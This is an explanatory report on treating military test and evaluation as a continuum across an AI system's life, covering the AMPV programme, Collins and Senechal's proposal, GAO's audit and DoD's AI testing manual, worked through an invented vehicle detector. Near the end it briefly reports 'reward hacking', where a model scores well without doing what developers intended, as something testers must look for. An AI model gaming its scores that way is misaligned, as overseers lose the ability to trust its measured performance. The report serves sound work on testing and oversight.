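# Test and Evaluation as a Lifecycle Continuum for Military AI

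## How military systems are tested before and after fielding

In test and evaluation, testers collect evidence about how a military system performs (the test) and judge that evidence against stated criteria (the evaluation) to find out whether the system does what its users need. Armed forces have traditionally done most of this at a few formal events before a system reaches troops in large numbers, and they still do. In a 2023 article, Christopher Collins and Kenneth Senechal proposed that the Pentagon instead treat test and evaluation as a continuum that begins when planners identify a need and continues for as long as units use the system. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit for Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the idea had entered neither policy nor general practice. As of March 2026, according to GAO, officials planned to revise the test policies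 by the end of the year.

### The kinds of test and the people who run them

Contractors and government testers both run developmental tests, in which they look for faults and check the design against its specifications. An independent military organisation runs operational tests to find out whether typical users can do their mission with the system in realistic conditions. Government teams also run live-fire tests, in which they shoot at the system to learn how well it survives, or with it to learn how lethal it is.

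For example, a hypothetical AI aid that marks vehicles in drone video might be required to find at least 80% of them. In a developmental test, engineers run it on footage in which people have already labelled every vehicle, and count how many it finds. In an operational test, analysts from a real drone unit use it on a night shift, over a bad data link, with an opposing force that hides its lorries. The aid might find 85% of the vehicles in the laboratory and still be useless to the unit, perhaps because it marks so many rocks as vehicles that the analysts switch it off.

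The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing. Under that instruction, the programme office, which buys the system, plans and funds the testing and tracks the faults found. A service test agency designs and runs the operational test and writes its own report. The Army's agency, the Army Test and Evaluation Command, also does developmental testing; the Navy and the Air Force have their own operational testers. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), on the Secretary of Defense's staff, oversees the testing but does not run it. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the plans, observes the testing, analyses the data separately and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. A separate decision authority, usually a senior acquisition official, decides whether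 to buy the system.

An early operational assessment may rely on documents, models and data from the contractor. In a later one, which the Army may call a limited user test, trained troops use pre-production articles. The main test is the initial operational test, which uses production-representative equipment in dedicated field trials. Programmes on a faster purchasing route for prototypes hold a demonstration instead. Follow-on tests take place after fielding, when the system, its mission or the threat has changed.

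### An ordinary programme: the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle

The Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV) is a tracked vehicle that replaces the M113 and carries supplies, casualties, command posts and mortars for armoured brigades. BAE Systems builds it, and the Army expects to acquire nearly 3,000 over twenty years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)* (2025).

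According to the schedule in the Department of Defense's 2021 report on the programme, developmental testing began in July 2017, about a year after the critical design review. At this stage, testers are mostly trying to learn what to fix and whether the design is ready for soldiers to try.

Soldiers tried BAE's prototypes in a limited user test in September 2018. DOT&E and the Army's test command identified 24 items for BAE to correct, and the initial operational test was to check the corrections. The Army still approved low-rate production in January 2019, and DOT&E recorded that the programme office had identified engineering fixes for the deficiencies. Low-rate production is a deliberately small first run. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, its purposes are to supply articles for the operational test, set up a production base and allow an orderly increase in the production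 rate.

BAE delivered the first vehicle in August 2020, by which time it was reportedly six to eight months behind in supplying vehicles for testing. The Congressional Research Service attributes the delay to production problems and the pandemic. From May 2021 to May 2022, the Army ran 35 live-fire events on complete, production-representative vehicles. In the initial operational test in July 2022, units from an armoured brigade carried out tactical missions against an opposing force while facing electronic warfare and cyber threats.

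DOT&E's *Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)*, an annual-report entry, summarises its January 2023 report to Congress, which found the vehicles effective, suitable (reliable and supportable enough for field use) and survivable against specified threats when fitted with reactive armour tiles. Medical staff in the treatment variant had to work hunched over or on their knees because the interior was too low, and debris filled the grooved tracks on which the treatment table slid. The command variant's fixed layout did not suit staff working without digital systems. The fleet also missed its requirement for average distance between breakdowns serious enough to abort a mission, though DOT&E judged that this cut the chance of completing a mission by less than 5% and had no operational impact. An engineer could have found the missed reliability figure by checking the specification, but finding the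 problems in the treatment variant required soldiers doing the job.

The first brigade to receive the AMPV had its full set on 13 March 2023, a few months before the full-rate production decision that the big test was meant to inform. The Army's acquisition executive made that decision in the summer (DOT&E gives July in one annual report and June in a later one), and in September the Army awarded a $797 million contract for the first order.

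Testing continued piecemeal after that. The programme office changed the command variant's interior and planned to verify its reliability fixes in production testing in 2024. DOT&E reports that soldiers fitted and removed a new rubber track in February 2025, and that the Army then scheduled live-fire tests of the track for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, ahead of a production decision in early 2027. Such tests are an ordinary part of sustainment, and each takes place because someone chose to examine a particular question, usually because the Army wanted to change a part.

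### Why the test works as a gate

Testing has legal force at the full-rate production decision. Under the U.S. Code, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational test and DOT&E's report has reached the Secretary and the congressional defence committees. The law does not require the report to be favourable, so a decision authority may buy a system that DOT&E has called ineffective. It also does not prevent a system from being fielded before the full-rate decision, as the AMPV's first brigade shows. It does ensure that officials and Congress receive the test findings before the large contracts are awarded.

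Independence is the oldest reason for the arrangement. In 1971, according to the National Academies, Congress required the Pentagon to start reporting operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign the tests to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. Congress created DOT&E in 1983. The law now bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and a contractor that helped develop the system cannot help set the criteria for judging it. These rules are needed because people are poor judges of results that test their own assumptions. GAO's auditors describe programmes that win approval on optimistic assumptions about how testing will go and then do worse than expected.

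An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not meet the legal requirement for an operational test. The 2024 instruction also requires trained operators, realistic combat conditions, and equipment built with the parts and processes intended for the production run.

Keeping the test record fixed gets less attention, but it may matter most for AI. Suppose the vehicle detector meets 100 vehicles in its operational test and finds 78, which is too few to pass. Someone then points out that three of the missed vehicles were under camouflage nets, argues that nobody could have expected the detector to see them, and removes them from the count. The detector has now found 78 of 97, or 80.4%, and it passes. Excluding those vehicles may be justified, but the decision has to be made before the test, when nobody knows whether it would help or hurt the result.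 The Department of Defense instruction therefore requires DOT&E to approve the plan beforehand and the test lead to record and sign any revision. A test with lost or missing data is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. Once a review group has authenticated the data, testers must mark them, keep them apart from the rest and leave them unchanged. The law also requires that Congress receive the report in exactly the form and content that the Secretary saw.

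The public now has less access to that record. DOT&E has taken its annual reports off its open website, and reading them now requires a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Two members of Congress have demanded an explanation. The office has also lost much of its staff, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that this had reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 programmes then on its list.

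The gate's standing drawback is that it comes late. Faults that soldiers found in the AMPV in 2018 did not get an operational check until 2022. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had historically kept findings to themselves until someone signed the report, so the people who could fix a problem heard about it long after testers found it. Major programmes now expect to take roughly 12 years to deliver a first capability. GAO does not blame testing for this, arguing that tests mostly expose problems that were there from the start. Even so, a fault costs more to fix in a finished design than in a drawing.

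### What AI changes

Engineers designed the AMPV's suspension and can roughly predict from the drawings how it will behave on an untested slope. The vehicle detector's way of recognising a lorry came instead from training, which adjusted millions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model's answers matched a large set of labelled examples. Its behaviour on anything unlike those examples is hard to predict without testing. The test must therefore use footage that the developer did not train on, or the score will partly reflect memorised examples. Under the 2024 instruction, the programme manager appoints a trusted agent, who works with the test organisations to identify datasets for independent testing.

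Another difficulty is that an AI model may be replaced between tests. By statute, DOT&E's opinion covers the "items or components actually tested". The AMPV soldiers drove in 2022 was much the same vehicle the Army bought in 2023. A programme on the Pentagon's route for software, however, must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and the instruction encourages more frequent releases. A detector on that route could have gone through three or four models in the nearly four years between the AMPV's limited user test and its initial operational test.

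A new model can also be better on average but worse at detecting the most important targets. For example, suppose the test footage contains 80 lorries and 20 armoured carriers. The old model finds 64 lorries and 18 carriers, or 82% of the vehicles. The new one finds 76 lorries and 10 carriers, which raises the total to 86%, but it misses half the carriers.

Performance can also drift, meaning that it changes because the inputs, the setting or the use have moved away from those that testers covered. Suppose the detector finds 85% of vehicles on bare ground and 60% in snow, and was tested on bare ground. The unit then moves north, where a quarter of the vehicles in its video stand in snow. The detector now finds 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 60, or just under 79%, which is below its requirement, though no one has changed the software. An AMPV's crew will notice a worn track, but the analysts may not notice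 this drop because a missed vehicle leaves no mark on the screen.

The instruction briefly addresses drift. It requires the programme manager, working with the testers, to set up a process, metrics and trigger criteria for checking whether a system has degraded in service. Its example triggers are the passage of time and a change of mission or environment, but each programme decides how much time or change is enough. Testers must also plan "more dynamic" follow-on tests for systems that evolve quickly, including AI.

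The discussion so far assumes a frozen model, whose weights stay the same between updates. Given the same video and settings, it behaves next month as it did in the test, so its performance can drift only if conditions around it change. A model that learns in use adjusts its weights as it works, so from the first mission it is no longer quite the model that was tested, and two units that began with identical copies may soon have different detectors. It might adapt to snow without help, but it might equally learn errors from a week of misleading video, or from an enemy who has worked out what data it learns from.

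The American rules suit frozen models, which developers retrain and release in versions. Operational tests must use equipment representative of what the services will field, and upgrades need a new interoperability certificate before fielding. Both requirements work only if a version stays unchanged long enough for testers to examine it. US forces therefore probably field mostly frozen models, though this is an inference from the procedures, not a count of what units have. The drift provision would apply whether or not a model is frozen. The invented detector is frozen between updates.

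Continuous evaluation would add evidence between the formal tests. Testers would start during design, every replacement model would be checked before release, and records from real missions would show when the detector was being used outside the conditions of its last test. But much of that evidence would come from users and the maker's own instruments, under conditions nobody had fixed in advance, so the independence and settled record that the gate protects would need another safeguard.

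## Where the idea of a testing continuum came from and what it claims

Test specialists were asking for a "continuum" of testing for ships and boats almost twenty years before Collins and Senechal published their article. They complained largely about money, because testers kept finding faults in finished designs, when repairs cost the most.

### The versions of 2005 and 2007

In *Interweaving Test and Evaluation throughout the Systems Engineering Process*, Tribble (2005) complained that the services still used testing mainly to verify final designs and kept contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests separate. Tribble, an analyst working on the operational test of a new Navy destroyer, wanted testers to help officials write the requirements, because testers could spot a requirement that nobody could measure or that made little sense in combat. He called this pushing testing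 "to the left", because programme charts run from left to right, and people in the field still talk about "shifting left".

Tribble's best evidence came from early operational assessments, in which testers review a design before detailed work on it begins. In the design of the LPD 17 amphibious ship, reviewers found obstructions, traffic choke points and blind spots in the weapons' fields of fire. Tribble wrote that the cost of correcting a major fault in a ship rises exponentially once detailed design and construction start, but he gave no figure for what any review had saved.

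Tribble's continuum runs from the start of a programme to the system's disposal, but he wrote only a short passage about the years after fielding. In that phase, testers would confirm that a system needed an upgrade and then test the upgrade much as they had tested the original. He still expected testing to culminate in a check of the final product after low-rate production, the same point as the existing gate. He admitted that earlier studies had recommended many of the same reforms and that programmes had mostly not carried them out, often because of politics and business culture.

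Two years later, Jacobs, Gaver and colleagues (2007), in *A Continuum of Testing*, compared testing weapons with testing medicines. A drug company tests in the laboratory, then on animals, then on patients, and can stop at any point, because discovering a serious side effect after the drug goes on sale is very costly. The presenters, who included a DOT&E official, wanted military systems to be tested under realistic conditions just as early. They reported that systems generally did better in developmental tests than in operational ones. Army data from two periods between 1985 and 2000 showed that only 41% of systems met their reliability requirement in operational tests in one period, and only 20% in the other.

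They also calculated how early testing might help. In their model, a programme has a fixed budget for tests, repairs and copies of a single-use system. Copies may carry design defects, and a mission fails if a defect activates. Early tests and repairs cost less than late ones, but some defects are hard to trigger in an early test. The programme runs early tests until a set number in a row reveal no defect, does the same with late tests, and spends the rest of the money on copies.

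With cheap early tests that had a 1% chance of triggering any given hard defect, the best plan was to stop after two clean early tests and four clean late ones, which gave an expected 617 successful missions. With more expensive early tests that had a 15% chance, the best plan was to stop after five clean early tests and three clean late ones, which gave an expected 726, about 18% more. Both programmes tested early, so the gain came from making the early tests better at exposing hard defects. The model also assumes that engineers remove every defect they find, though the presenters noted that removal sometimes fails in practice.

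Their real example was an inflatable boat for Navy special forces. Operational testers and the boat's users tried competing prototypes in realistic conditions before the Navy signed a production contract. The winner met or exceeded all its operational requirements, and its early reliability was much better than that of the craft it replaced. The Navy could afford several prototypes of a small boat, but not of an aircraft carrier.

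After 2007, the main addition was digital modelling. In its 2018 Digital Engineering Strategy, the Pentagon set five goals: base decisions on models, keep one authoritative source of data, adopt new engineering technology, build shared infrastructure, and train people to use it. DOT&E's strategy, updated in 2022, also has five aims: test the way forces fight, speed up the delivery of weapons that work, make forces more survivable, develop ways to test "weapon systems built to change over time", and build a lasting test workforce. The term "continuum" had entered policy by December 2021, when the Department of the Air Force described its test programmes in an instruction as an "efficient continuum of integrated testing throughout the system life cycle".

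### The 2023 article

*Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023) therefore contained little that was entirely new, though it gave the idea its fullest statement. Collins was executive director of the Pentagon's developmental test office, and Senechal directed a test reform at Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and buys aircraft. Neither represented the independent operational testers.

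Collins and Senechal describe current practice as one kind of test after another, each producing limited information from a few expensive events. The earlier stages concentrate on specifications, so testers learn late whether the system helps anyone carry out a mission. If it doesn't, the programme has usually not set aside the time or money for a large repair, and managers often cut functions to keep the delivery date. They add that current practice does not explicitly account for AI that keeps changing during development and use.

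Engineers often draw a programme as a V. The left side covers breaking a need into requirements and designs, and the right side covers assembling and testing the result. Collins and Senechal want testing to begin on the left side and continue throughout, so that design and testing happen together and the V "collapses".

The continuum as they define it has three attributes. The first, "capability and outcome focused testing", means that even the earliest trials should bear on the mission. From the start, engineers testing the vehicle detector would include night footage sent over a bad data link, because analysts will have to work with such footage. They would also test whether analysts find more vehicles with the detector than without it.

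The "agile, scalable evaluation framework" is a plan that begins before the programme formally exists. It lists the information needed for future decisions and the test, model or experiment that will supply it. The team updates the plan as results arrive.

"Enhanced test design" means choosing tests to fill the gaps in that plan. It relies on statistics, including Bayesian methods, which update an estimate with each new result. It also includes measuring whether soldiers trust an AI system as much as it deserves.

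Collins and Senechal name three things that would make the continuum possible. Test ranges would mix live forces, people in simulators and wholly simulated units, so that testers could try the detector on hundreds of simulated lorries alongside a few real ones. Staff would need training in digital tools. They consider the most important to be a shared "model-based environment" where engineers and testers keep their models, plans and test data. As the system matures, its design models could become digital twins, computer models of particular vehicles or aircraft that engineers update with data from the real ones.

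With these in place, the Pentagon could replace "design-build-test-fix-test" with "model-test-validate-design-test". Collins and Senechal do not define the steps. For the detector, engineers would probably start by modeling the drone, its camera and its data link, and running a trial version of the detector through simulated missions. They would then fly a few real sorties to check the simulation, correct it, and use it to settle the design. Finally, they would test the design. The team might learn, before anyone buys the radios, that the data link ruins the detector's performance.

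The loop depends heavily on the validation step. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, learned this from an autonomous dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. As the researcher Josh Wallin recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation led safety pilots to switch the program off when it flew a real aircraft. Wallin concludes that developers should bring in operators much earlier, which supports Collins and Senechal. The case is also a reason for caution about relying on simulated results.

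Offices across the Pentagon and industry had already started many separate modelling projects, so Collins and Senechal asked for a central register to prevent duplicated and incompatible work. They also wanted an agreed score for how far to trust each model. They expected engineers and testers to have trouble merging their working methods, and proposed starting with new programmes, where there was less to undo.

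### Testing earlier and testing after fielding

The article claims that testers should start earlier and that they should continue after fielding. These claims need different evidence, and a programme could do either without the other. The Army could have put medics in a mock-up of the AMPV's treatment variant years before production and then never studied the vehicle again after brigades received it. A unit could also closely monitor a detector that had been tested only once, late in development.

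Collins and Senechal argue in detail for earlier testing but say much less about the years after fielding. They write that digital twins could support systems in service, and that software and AI that keep changing will need repeated testing to keep people's trust. They list the second point as a challenge and do not offer a solution. They do not say which mission records a unit should keep, who would check them for missed vehicles, or how large a fall in performance should prompt a new test. Their argument also relies on systems learning or changing, but a detector whose model stays fixed still needs monitoring when its unit moves into snow.

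Collins and Senechal are just as brief about decisions. They refer often to decision makers and their "decision space", but they do not say which official would decide what, or how much evidence would be enough. The legal gate before full-rate production, despite its faults, at least specifies a required test and the office that must report on it. If the vehicle detector found 88% of vehicles in simulation and 78% in its operational test, and the unit's own records then suggested 83%, Collins and Senechal offer no rule for which figure to compare with the 80% requirement.

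Collins and Senechal mention independence only once, in an endnote. Testers already fill in a planning table, the Integrated Decision Support Key, which matches decisions to the data they need. Collins and Senechal think it unfortunate that developmental and operational testers must still build independent evaluation frameworks from this table, because doing so encourages serial thinking. A single framework would save duplicated work, but if it left out a condition such as snow, neither group of testers would be likely to notice. Collins and Senechal do not propose to abolish the operational test, and they say that live testing remains necessary.

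Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has been more specific about who might do the testing. At the event covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that AI updates may arrive within hours or days, and he doubted that units at war could send each one back to a central test facility. He suggested, as an idea to work through, that some soldiers might qualify as AI testers and wear a patch to show it. He also worried that competition with China would tempt the Pentagon to cut testing short.

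### The Pentagon takes up the term

The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment adopted the idea but added "developmental" to the idea's name. Its web page *developmental Test & Evaluation as a Continuum*, as it stood in July 2025, describes a "campaign of learning" that starts with early experiments and continues after fielding for learning systems and frequently updated software. The page extends the definition of developmental testing to include testing during operations and sustainment. The added word narrows the idea because this office writes policy for developmental tests, while DOT&E writes it for operational ones. The office also plans to use the decision support key both before and after a formal purchase, which should clarify what information a decision needs but leaves open how much is enough.

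An official told GAO that the office was preparing a communications strategy and looking for "pathfinder" programmes to try the practices. The office had also drafted a new developmental test instruction that would require a campaign of learning throughout a capability's life. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed no such instruction as of June 2026. It listed two guidebooks from early 2025, on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems and of software, but programmes generally don't have to follow guidance.

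The vocabulary of continuous testing has spread faster than the rules for it. According to the agenda of ITEA's March 2026 *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, a professional meeting, DOT&E's technical director was to lead a panel on turning testing from a "final gate" into a continuous source of learning. In *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, Gaydon and Barrett (2026) pleaded "guilty" on behalf of the Army Test and Evaluation Command to the charge that testing costs too much and takes too long, and wrote that the command was fundamentally changing its linear sequence of tests.

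The developmental test office has also proposed an engineering method called Continuous Integration Test and Evaluation. Fisher, Jimenez and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Integration Test and Evaluation Concept of Operations*, summarise it as "integrate and test early, small, and often". They concede that the Pentagon has wanted earlier and more frequent testing for decades and that previous efforts failed. They expect a better result this time because engineers can now describe hardware in models that run like software, so a team can join and test the parts of an aircraft before building them. This is plausible, but an example of a programme that had done it and recorded the savings would strengthen the argument.

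### What GAO's auditors checked

In an audit that ran from August 2023 to December 2025, GAO checked the Pentagon's and the services' binding policies for four practices it had identified at leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, give testers digital twins and shared data, and collect users' feedback throughout. GAO found some of this in the rules for software and urgent purchases, but little in the rules for major programmes and for the faster prototype route, which together account for most spending on weapons.

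The auditors then read the plans of eight programmes:

- **Air Force:** the T-7A trainer, new sensors for the F-22, and the F-35
- **Army:** a soldier's headset, the XM30 infantry vehicle, and the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft
- **Navy:** the Ford-class carrier and a landing craft

GAO chose the eight programmes from unclassified ones on which it already had work under way, and favoured those that officials or documents had identified as possible users of modern design tools or test methods. Eight programmes cannot represent the whole Pentagon, but a sample selected this way should have included some that had adopted the practices. GAO found no evidence that any of the eight had put them into operation.

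Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice while drawing up the acquisition strategy, and some programmes formed their test teams only after the strategy was complete. The T-7A's strategy did not provide for timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. Air Force officials told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. The Army's programme for a new assault aircraft planned to use digital tools, but within the old sequence of tests. Navy testers said that many programmes put off testing while they worked on other problems, and that the rules give managers no incentive to involve testers sooner.

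GAO made 13 recommendations. It asked the Secretary of Defense and each of the three military departments to make the same three changes: involve testers in acquisition strategies, require iterative testing with digital twins, and include user agreements in test plans to set out how users will give feedback. The thirteenth was for the Pentagon's acquisition office to require testers' advice in its own policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy rejected user agreements, saying that its policy already has programmes work with fleet operators. GAO replied that this does not amount to a process for continuing feedback.

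According to GAO, all 13 recommendations were open as of March 2026. The Air Force aimed to finish its changes by the end of 2026 and the Army by the end of 2027. The Navy also gave the end of 2027 as the date for two of its three recommendations, and the acquisition office expected to finish in January 2028. The Secretary's November 2025 memorandum, which ordered less test oversight, came too late for the auditors to assess.

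### Which benefits anyone has measured

GAO measured how far the Pentagon had adopted certain practices but did not determine whether they would work there. During the review, the Pentagon asked GAO to estimate what the recommendations would cost and save. GAO gave no estimate and answered that the Pentagon should weigh the costs itself. GAO's case relies on what leading companies do, which is reasonable evidence that the practices are feasible but weaker evidence that they cause success, since less successful companies may do the same things.

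The claim that early testing exposes faults sooner has the best support. Tribble's ship reviews and the Navy's boat are real cases, though advocates picked them and neither has a comparison programme. It is very plausible that finding faults earlier saves money, but the figures from Jacobs and colleagues come from a model that assumes early repairs are cheaper.

There is no comparable evidence that a continuum delivers weapons faster. GAO found that the average time major programmes expect to take to deliver a first capability rose from 10 years in 2019 to about 12 in 2025, even though the Pentagon rewrote its purchasing rules in between to speed up delivery. The two averages cover different sets of programmes, so they show little about the effect of any one reform. Collins and Senechal say that some people already use their loop, and cite a 2021 trade-press article as an example. Fisher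 and colleagues point to the defence company Anduril, which described its development method on its own website.

The pathfinder programmes could supply better evidence if their managers logged when testers found each serious fault, when an earlier test could have found it, and what the repair cost, and then compared the results with similar programmes run the old way. GAO reports no such comparison.

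There is even less evidence for the claim about testing after fielding. For the vehicle detector, useful measurements would include how many weeks after the move into snow someone noticed the fall in performance, and how many false alarms the monitoring raised in the meantime. Neither Collins and Senechal nor GAO gives such figures for any system in service.

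## Planning what evidence each decision needs

Test teams can measure a detector in dozens of ways, and Collins and Senechal do not settle which measurement should count toward an official's decision. Planners settle this in advance in a lifecycle evidence plan. They begin with the decisions officials will face: whether to give the system to a first unit, whether to extend it to other units or places, whether to install each update, whether to keep using it, and when to withdraw it. For each decision, they write the claim that must be true for the answer to be yes. Then they name the evidence that would support the claim, who will supply it, and what result would count as a pass.

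The Integrated Decision Support Key, the table testers already use to match decisions to data, could hold most of this, though planners would have to add the claims and the pass marks. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the programme manager draws up the key with the chief developmental tester, the chief engineer and a representative of the operational test agency. The department thinks an AI programme will probably need a first version of the key to pass its earliest review. It also advises planners to mark each test as a single event, a repeated one or a nearly continuous one. Developers usually train several models before one is satisfactory, which makes the schedule hard to predict.

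The guidebook sets different questions for testers as a programme progresses. At the start, they ask whether enough suitable data exist to train and test a model. During development, they assess the test plans and simulations, and what the results so far show about risk. By the full-rate production decision, they also need to judge whether the programme has adequate plans to maintain and retest its datasets, models and the whole system.

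### What the vehicle detector does

The vehicle detector in this invented example runs on a drone unit's ground station and draws a box around each vehicle it finds in live video. The contractor trained it on labelled footage (supervised learning). An analyst watches the same video, decides which boxes are correct and reports to headquarters. The detector does not aim or fire anything. The contractor plans to release a new version every six months. One drone company will use it first, over bare ground by day and night.

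The detector must find at least 80% of the vehicles present and draw no more than ten false boxes an hour. Engineers call the first measure recall. Precision, a related measure, is the share of boxes that contain a vehicle.

The limit on false boxes guards against a problem that the Department of Defense guidebook illustrates with a hypothetical chemical-weapon alarm. If the contractor is paid for catching every attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and the alarm will go off more and more often, perhaps until troops cannot use it. Similarly, a contractor paid only for recall could give the analysts too many false boxes to work with.

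"Present" needs a definition too. In the detector's trials, the opposing force logs the position of every vehicle, and a vehicle counts as present if it was in the camera's view for three seconds, even if it was under a net. Writing that rule before the flights would have prevented the later argument about removing three netted vehicles from the score.

### The argument between the claim and the evidence

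An assurance case is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. Suppose the claim is that the detector will find 80% of the vehicles the drone company meets on bare ground, and the evidence is that it found 340 of 400 in a field trial. The evidence does not establish the claim unless the trial vehicles were of the kinds the company will meet and were hidden as an enemy would hide them. The video must also have come over the radio link the company will use, the contractor must never have seen the footage, and the version tested must be the one the company will install.

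A reviewer can check each statement and may find one false. The last one is more likely to be false than it seems, because engineers often compress or convert a model to run on smaller hardware, which may change its behavior. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains the Department of Defense's operational testing rules for AI, tells testers to consider this effect.

The most useful question to ask about an assurance case is how its evidence could be right and its claim still wrong. For example, all 400 vehicles may have driven past in one dry week, while the company will arrive in the rainy season. The planners can add wet-weather flights, narrow the claim to dry ground, or record that the decision authority accepts the gap. Any of these saves readers of the test report from guessing whether the evidence covers wet conditions.

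The argument is the part most often missing, probably because nobody has the job of writing it. Requirements staff supply the claims when they write down what the system must do, and testers supply the evidence in their reports. The manual comes closest to requiring an argument where it instructs testers to "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space" of operations, but it prescribes no form for this rationale. In the guidebook, a programme needs safety certificates before service personnel take part in an operational test, and these are based on assurance-case documents and developmental test data. The assurance-case documents give the safety claims an argument, but a claim that the detector finds 80% of vehicles needs one just as much.

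For older systems such as the AMPV, testers could often rely on physics, without a written argument, to infer performance between tested points. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning models do not always behave smoothly between those points, so standard statistical test designs tend to make them look more predictable than they are. For example, a detector that works at noon and at midnight may fail at dusk, when long shadows cross the road.

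### Pass marks and the detector's plan

The 80% requirement applies to all the vehicles the detector will meet, but a trial includes only a sample of them. If the planners require 80 detections out of 100 vehicles, a detector whose true rate is 75% will pass about 15% of the time by luck. If they require 87, a detector at exactly 80% will pass less than 5% of the time, but a good one, at 85%, will pass only about a third of the time. With 400 vehicles, a pass mark of 334 still keeps the 80% detector's chance of passing below 5%, and the 85% detector passes about four times in five.

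These calculations treat every vehicle as a separate trial. Twenty lorries in one convoy, filmed in one pass, are closer to a single trial than to twenty, so the planners should spread the 400 vehicles over many flights, places and times of day.

The detector's plan fits in a short table. The numbers are illustrative, and a real programme would set its own based on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

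| Decision | Claim | Evidence and who supplies it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fielding | The detector meets its requirements on bare ground, by day and night | Operational test with 400 logged vehicles, run by the service test agency | At least 334 found; no more than ten false boxes an hour |
| Wider fielding | It does as well over the new units' ground | A designed test on that ground by the test agency; fault reports from the first company | The same marks on the new ground; no serious fault still open |
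| Each update | The new version is good enough, and no worse at finding armoured carriers | The test agency runs old and new versions on the same withheld footage | The first-fielding marks, and at least as many carriers found as before |
| Continued use | The detector still finds 80% where the company now works | Each week, labellers outside the company mark the vehicles in a randomly chosen hour of its video | 80% over each month; a lower figure triggers a designed test |
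| Withdrawal | The company would do as well without it | The test agency gives the same video to analysts with and without the detector | Analysts without it find as many, and the contractor has no fix within 30 days |

The update row would block a version that finds more vehicles overall but misses half the armoured carriers. Programmes easily forget the withdrawal row because people have little career incentive to fill it in, and a system with no stated grounds for withdrawal tends to stay in use by default. The continued-use row is vulnerable to lapses in the weekly labelling. If the labellers are too busy to do it, the claim loses its support without any score falling. The planners therefore have to decide beforehand how to respond to a lapse, and suspending the detector after a month without labels would be a reasonable rule.

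### What the Pentagon requires for AI

DOT&E issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* in December 2024, on the same day as the general instruction on operational testing. It applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every purchasing route. Its most specific rules concern data, which it divides into four kinds:

- **Training datasets**, from which developers teach the model. Nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance.
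- **Validation datasets**, drawn from the same population, with which developers check how well the model is learning and adjust the settings that control the learning.
- **Test datasets**, with which developers and testers measure the finished model. They share these so that both measure it in the same way.
- **Independent test datasets**, which have no item in common with the other three and which testers do not share with developers. They must represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include examples unlike the training data.

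If the contractor trains thirty versions of the detector, scores them all on the shared test set and delivers the best, some of that version's lead will be luck with that particular footage. Testing it on the independent set, which the contractor hasn't seen, corrects for this. The independent set protects less with each use, because whenever the testers report which vehicles the detector missed so that the contractor can fix the fault, they also reveal something about the withheld footage.

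That is one reason for the independent set to grow. The Department of Defense describes it as becoming more comprehensive over time and covering more of the conditions in which forces operate. However, the Department lists this among the things that evaluation of the model "may include", so a programme could leave the set unchanged. The programme must still describe in its test strategy how it will develop and maintain the set. Anyone checking a programme's work should ask for that description, and then for the date when someone last added footage.

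A growing set also makes scores harder to compare, because a better version can score lower than its predecessor did on the smaller set. Suppose the third version of the detector finds 340 of the 400 vehicles in the original set, or 85%. The testers then add 100 vehicles in snow, and the fourth version finds 410 of the 500, or 82%. If the third version finds only 60 of the vehicles in snow, it scores 400 out of 500, or 80%, on the enlarged set, so the fourth version is better. The testers can see this only if they keep the old version and run it again, which is why the update row in the detector's plan requires both.

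The manual's remaining lifecycle rules cover the years after fielding. Testing must keep pace with changes to the model and continue into sustainment. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the design or the environment. Test organisations must help make it possible to detect drift promptly and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system starts to misbehave. Like the general instruction, the manual requires trigger criteria for new tests but leaves the numbers to each programme. A detector programme could therefore comply with a trigger as vague as "significant degradation", which would be close to useless, or one as specific as 80% over a month.

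The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which the department considers the most mature area for its test procedures. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to reach a goal, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these mature. The exclusion is slightly inconsistent, since test plans must still account for "hallucinations", which the manual's glossary defines as a fault in generated content. The manual covers the vehicle detector, but it would not cover a language model that the contractor added to turn the detector's boxes into a written summary for headquarters. The general instruction on operational testing would still cover the whole system, but the planners would have to write their own evidence requirements for the summaries, such as how often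 they mention a vehicle that is not there.

The guidebook goes a little further on these kinds of AI. For reinforcement learning, it tells testers to look for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. It describes generative AI testing as a discipline in its infancy and notes that testers may have to find out which unexpected tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the intended one. The department promised to cover both more fully in later releases.

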